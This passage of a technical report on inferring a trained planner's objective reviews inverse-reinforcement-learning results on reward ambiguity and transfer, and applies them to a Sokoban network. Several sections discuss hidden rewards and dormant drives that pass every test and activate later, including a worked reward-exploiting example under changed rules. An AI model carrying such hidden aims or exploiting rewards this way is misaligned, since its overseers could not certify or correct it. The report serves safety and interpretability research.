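A researcher who has run every available test will usually still have several possible objectives left. Skalse and colleagues point out that researchers often don't need to identify a unique reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. In the earlier example of two numbers that add up to ten, you can't tell what the numbers are, but you know their average is five.

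### Ambiguity tolerance

A use *tolerates* the ambiguity in some data if any two reward functions that yield the same data also yield the same answer for that use. So whether any of the remaining objectives lead to different answers matters more than how many remain.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate apply this test to a single game with fixed rules. If a noisy planner follows the Boltzmann rule described earlier and a researcher knows its action probabilities in every state, all the reward functions that fit those probabilities rank every policy for that game in the same order. The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the best play, the second-best play, or which of two strategies the planner would prefer. If the planner never makes mistakes, the reward functions that fit are only guaranteed to agree on which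 policies are best.

These guarantees depend on having the right model of the planner. A wrong guess about β, the Boltzmann planner's noise level, is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that every other mistake about a Boltzmann planner can change the ranking of policies.

### Three uses for an inferred objective

Someone who has decoded a Sokoban plan might want to predict the network's moves on familiar boards, predict its moves under new rules, or certify that it isn't pursuing anything harmful. Familiar boards here are those like the earlier example, where one box remains and its target is straight ahead of it, against the right-hand wall. The table shows when confusing the training reward with each rival objective would be harmless.

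| Rival | Familiar boards | New rules | Certifying that no aim is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward, doubled | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Shaped twin | Harmless | Harmless only if the shaping follows the new transitions and the discount factor stays the same | As for new rules |
| No step cost | Harmless on nearly all boards | Matters if saving steps conflicts with early bonuses | Usually harmless |
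| Boxes against the right wall | Harmless | Matters | Matters |
| End the episode | Harmless | Matters, for example if the player can quit | Matters |
| Large reward in a distant corner | Harmless while the corner is far enough away | Matters | Matters |

Doubling is harmless throughout, as long as the researcher adjusts β if the planner is noisy. The scale matters for other purposes, such as deciding how large a penalty would deter the planner from some action.

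The right-wall objective becomes a problem when the rules change, for example if the player can pull boxes as well as push them. Under the training reward, the best plan is still to push the last box onto its target, which ends the level. A planner that earned 1 for every push against the right-hand wall would do better to push the box against an empty part of the wall, then repeatedly pull it back and push it again, earning 1 every second step. If the first such push came on the tenth of 120 remaining steps, this plan would be worth about 12.4, compared with 0.94 for going straight to the target.

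Certifying that the planner has no harmful aim is the most demanding use, because every remaining objective must rank harmful outcomes low in every situation the planner might meet. Predicting a move only requires the remaining objectives to imply the same move in one position. The earlier example shows how hard certification is, since a corner worth 15 had no effect on the plan from twenty steps away.

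### How much a wrong choice can cost

Skalse and Abate prove that an objective that fits a planner's behaviour in one setting can fail completely in another. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, the largest possible distance. If the rules change in even one state, two reward functions that both fitted the old behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart under the new rules. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any game where actions make a difference.

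For example, the old rules didn't allow pulling boxes, so the reward for a pull could have been anything without affecting the old behaviour. Once pulling is possible, that unknown reward may dominate the planner's choices.

This result allows rewards of any size that depend on the next state. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) instead assume that the reward is limited in size and depends only on the present state and action, and that the planner is noisy. They conclude that, under these assumptions, a reward inferred in one environment also works reasonably well in environments with sufficiently similar rules.

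They also show that two environments may be too few, even when the pair passes the rank test described earlier. In their example, there are two states, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in state 1. Its actions have no effect on which state comes next in the first environment and only a very slight effect in the second. The agent therefore acts almost at random in both, and the negative of its reward function fits its behavior almost as well as the true one.

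In a third environment, state 1 is permanent, and an agent in state 0 can either stay there or move to state 1. An agent trained on the reversed reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time. The average loss is 4.81, out of a best possible value of about 16.2. (The paper's printed formula for this environment lets the agent leave state 1 instead, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The published figure matches the version described here.)

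The rank test gives only a yes or a no, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with an angle, θ, that measures how different the two environments are. If the inferred reward explains the behaviour in both to within an error ε, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the planner's noise and the game. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. The bound explains which pairs of environments are informative, but it is far too loose to give a useful figure for Sokoban. For the usual kind of noisy planner, it includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and a discount factor of 0.97, that factor alone exceeds 10²¹.

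Typical losses are much smaller. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measured them in randomly generated games with 20 states and five actions in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each learner inferred a reward from 100 demonstrations by a noisy expert. The researchers then tested that reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss. They used two sets of ten training environments: one in which all pairs differed by similar amounts, and one in which some pairs were nearly alike and others very different.

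| How the learner used the 100 demonstrations | Worst loss, evenly varied set | Worst loss, unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred a reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copied the expert's moves from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Inferred a reward from all ten environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Inferred a reward, choosing the most informative environment each time | 0.029 | 0.126 |

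A reward inferred from a single environment did worse than copying the expert's moves. The inferred reward transferred better than a policy only when the learner had seen several environments, although better transfer is the usual argument for inferring a reward. Choosing environments carefully helped most in the uneven set, where taking them in turn wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates. Villin and colleagues also prove that some loss can remain, however many demonstrations the learner sees, if doing well in a new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

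In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, their method often chose unsolvable ones. If the expert wanders at random when it can't reach any goal, all the squares it can reach must be equally attractive. The same idea could help with certification in Sokoban. If a wall cuts the last box off from its target, the training reward gives the planner no reason to push that box anywhere, but a planner with a hidden reward in a corner would still push it there. Unsolvable boards could therefore expose aims that the reward for solving a level normally hides, though a researcher would need control boards to rule out a habit of pushing boxes.

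If several objectives remain and the researcher has to act on one policy, there are three common approaches, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare:

- **Best case:** pick any reward that fits and use its best policy. This often fails in new environments.
- **Worst case:** choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. This can be too cautious.
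- **Average case:** minimize the average loss over the rewards that fit. The result depends on how the researcher weights them. Even giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others.

Certifying a planner as safe requires considering the worst case, but the worst-case loss is infinite unless the researcher limits the size of the rewards. Without a limit, a place the planner has never visited could have an arbitrarily large reward. A safety claim based on an inferred objective should therefore state the limit and the reason for it.

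Methods that return a single reward still require this choice. For example, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the rewards that fit.

### Is there a single objective to find?

So far, this report has assumed that the planner has an objective, even if nobody can identify it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such a measure shows only how well a particular model of goals fits a system. They give three main reasons.

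**Granularity.** Any goal can be described more or less specifically. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it quickly. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. One can always add another condition, and there is no general way to decide when to stop.

Goals are multiply realizable, meaning that two systems, or two parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through completely different internal mechanisms. A probe that recognizes a goal in one network may therefore fail to recognize it in another.

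If an agent's goals depend partly on things outside the agent, examining its internals can't fully reveal those goals. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus, whether or not she knows it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice in which brain activity tracked the animals' progress through a task. They take this as evidence that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. The Sokoban network may be similar, since researchers have found routes to targets in it but no separate representation of why the routes should go there.

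To support their argument, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points, but the clusters' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then tested whether a linear or a non-linear classifier could identify each network's task from its raw weights. Neither did better than chance.

This shows that one can't assume a generic classifier will find a goal in raw weights. It is weak evidence about planners, for several reasons:

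- The small networks sorted points into groups. They did not compare future outcomes, so "goal" here means only the task that the researchers trained them on.
- Sokoban researchers read activations while the network plays, and test their readings by changing them. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers saw only a list of weights.
- If a network has hidden units, they can change places without affecting what it computes. This scrambles the raw weights, so a classifier may fail even though the information is there. Running each network on new points from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

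Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers themselves might be the cause, but think the deeper reason is that networks do not encode goals directly. Multiple realizability has so far been less of a problem in Sokoban than they suggest, since all five networks that Taufeeque's group examined build routes in a similar way. However, these networks also share a design and a training method.

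The granularity objection is stronger, and ambiguity tolerance is the best reply to it. "Put boxes on targets" and "finish the level" are different descriptions, but a researcher who only needs to predict routes on solvable boards doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters for a board that can't be finished. The right level of detail therefore depends on the use, so Rajcic and Søgaard are partly right. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

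### Several drives instead of one objective

A network might also have different aims that guide its behaviour in different situations. Filan attributes a view like this to Alex Turner, a co-author of the maze study described earlier, but notes that this is his own reading of Turner. In this view, a trained network contains "shards", such as one that favours going to the cheese, and the most strongly active shard determines what the network does.

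If such drives always had the same relative weight, they would add up to a single objective, so the view is distinct only if the weights change with the situation. A complicated enough reward function could still describe the resulting behavior, but it would poorly predict behavior in new situations, where the balance between the drives might be different.

The maze network fits this picture fairly well. Garriga-Alonso told Filan that he thinks the theory is "more right than wrong" for trained networks in general, but that training on Sokoban, which is less forgiving than a maze, selected strongly for the single goal of solving levels.

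This is a good reason to expect one dominant aim on ordinary levels, but a weaker reason to expect only one, because training does not affect a drive that never changes the outcome of a training level. Taufeeque and colleagues report that some channels outside the plan hold information for simple move-selection rules, and they could not interpret 21 channels. Small additional drives would change predictions on familiar boards little, but they matter more for certification, since a drive that was inactive in every test could become active later.

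### A template for reporting

A paper that draws conclusions about a planner's objective should show which conclusions come from measurements and which from assumptions. The table lists entries, filled in from published work on Sokoban. It combines results from two separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on a symbolic version of the board, while Taufeeque's group trained theirs for 2 billion steps on images. A paper about one network should report only that network's results.

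| Entry | Published results for Sokoban |
|---|---|
| What researchers decoded | Where boxes will next leave each square and where the player will next enter it, using probes. Routes of boxes and the player, read from 59 of 96 channels |
| Evidence that the network uses the plan | Edits sent the agent or a box the long way round in 56% to 99% of levels, depending on the route type and layer. Resetting the 59 channels cut the solve rate by 57.6% |
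| Environments | Standard boards with four boxes, and specially built boards with two routes. Individual examples with extra boxes, no player or changing walls. One 40 by 40 level, which the network solved after researchers strengthened the weights that extend routes |
| Rivals tested and excluded | None in an experiment designed to separate objectives. The high solve rate excludes aims that fail on most boards, such as pushing boxes against the right wall |
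| Rivals that remain | Placing boxes, finishing the level, ending the episode, or leaving no target uncovered. Versions with a step cost, no step reward or a small step bonus. Scaled and shaped versions of these. Rewards in situations the network rarely meets |
| Assumptions about the planner | A stronger activation means a preferred route. The search favours routes that connect early and has some directional biases. One criterion applies across standard boards |
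| Assumptions about beliefs | The network represents walls, boxes and targets correctly on standard boards |
| Uses for which the remaining ambiguity is harmless | Predicting which routes the network will favour on standard, solvable boards |
| Uses for which it is not | Predicting moves under new rules or on unsolvable boards. Certifying that the network has no other aims |

The entry on excluded rivals is short because the studies were designed to show that the network plans and how, not to identify its objective. Several of the remaining rivals would be easy to test, for example using the boards described earlier with one stuck box.

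Researchers could report these results as follows: "On standard boards, the network builds routes from boxes to targets and usually follows them. When routes compete, it tends to keep the one that connects first. These findings do not establish whether it values placed boxes or finished levels, or what it would do if the rules changed." The statement "the network wants to solve Sokoban levels" may be true, but it also covers unsolvable boards and new rules, for which the published experiments provide little or no evidence.
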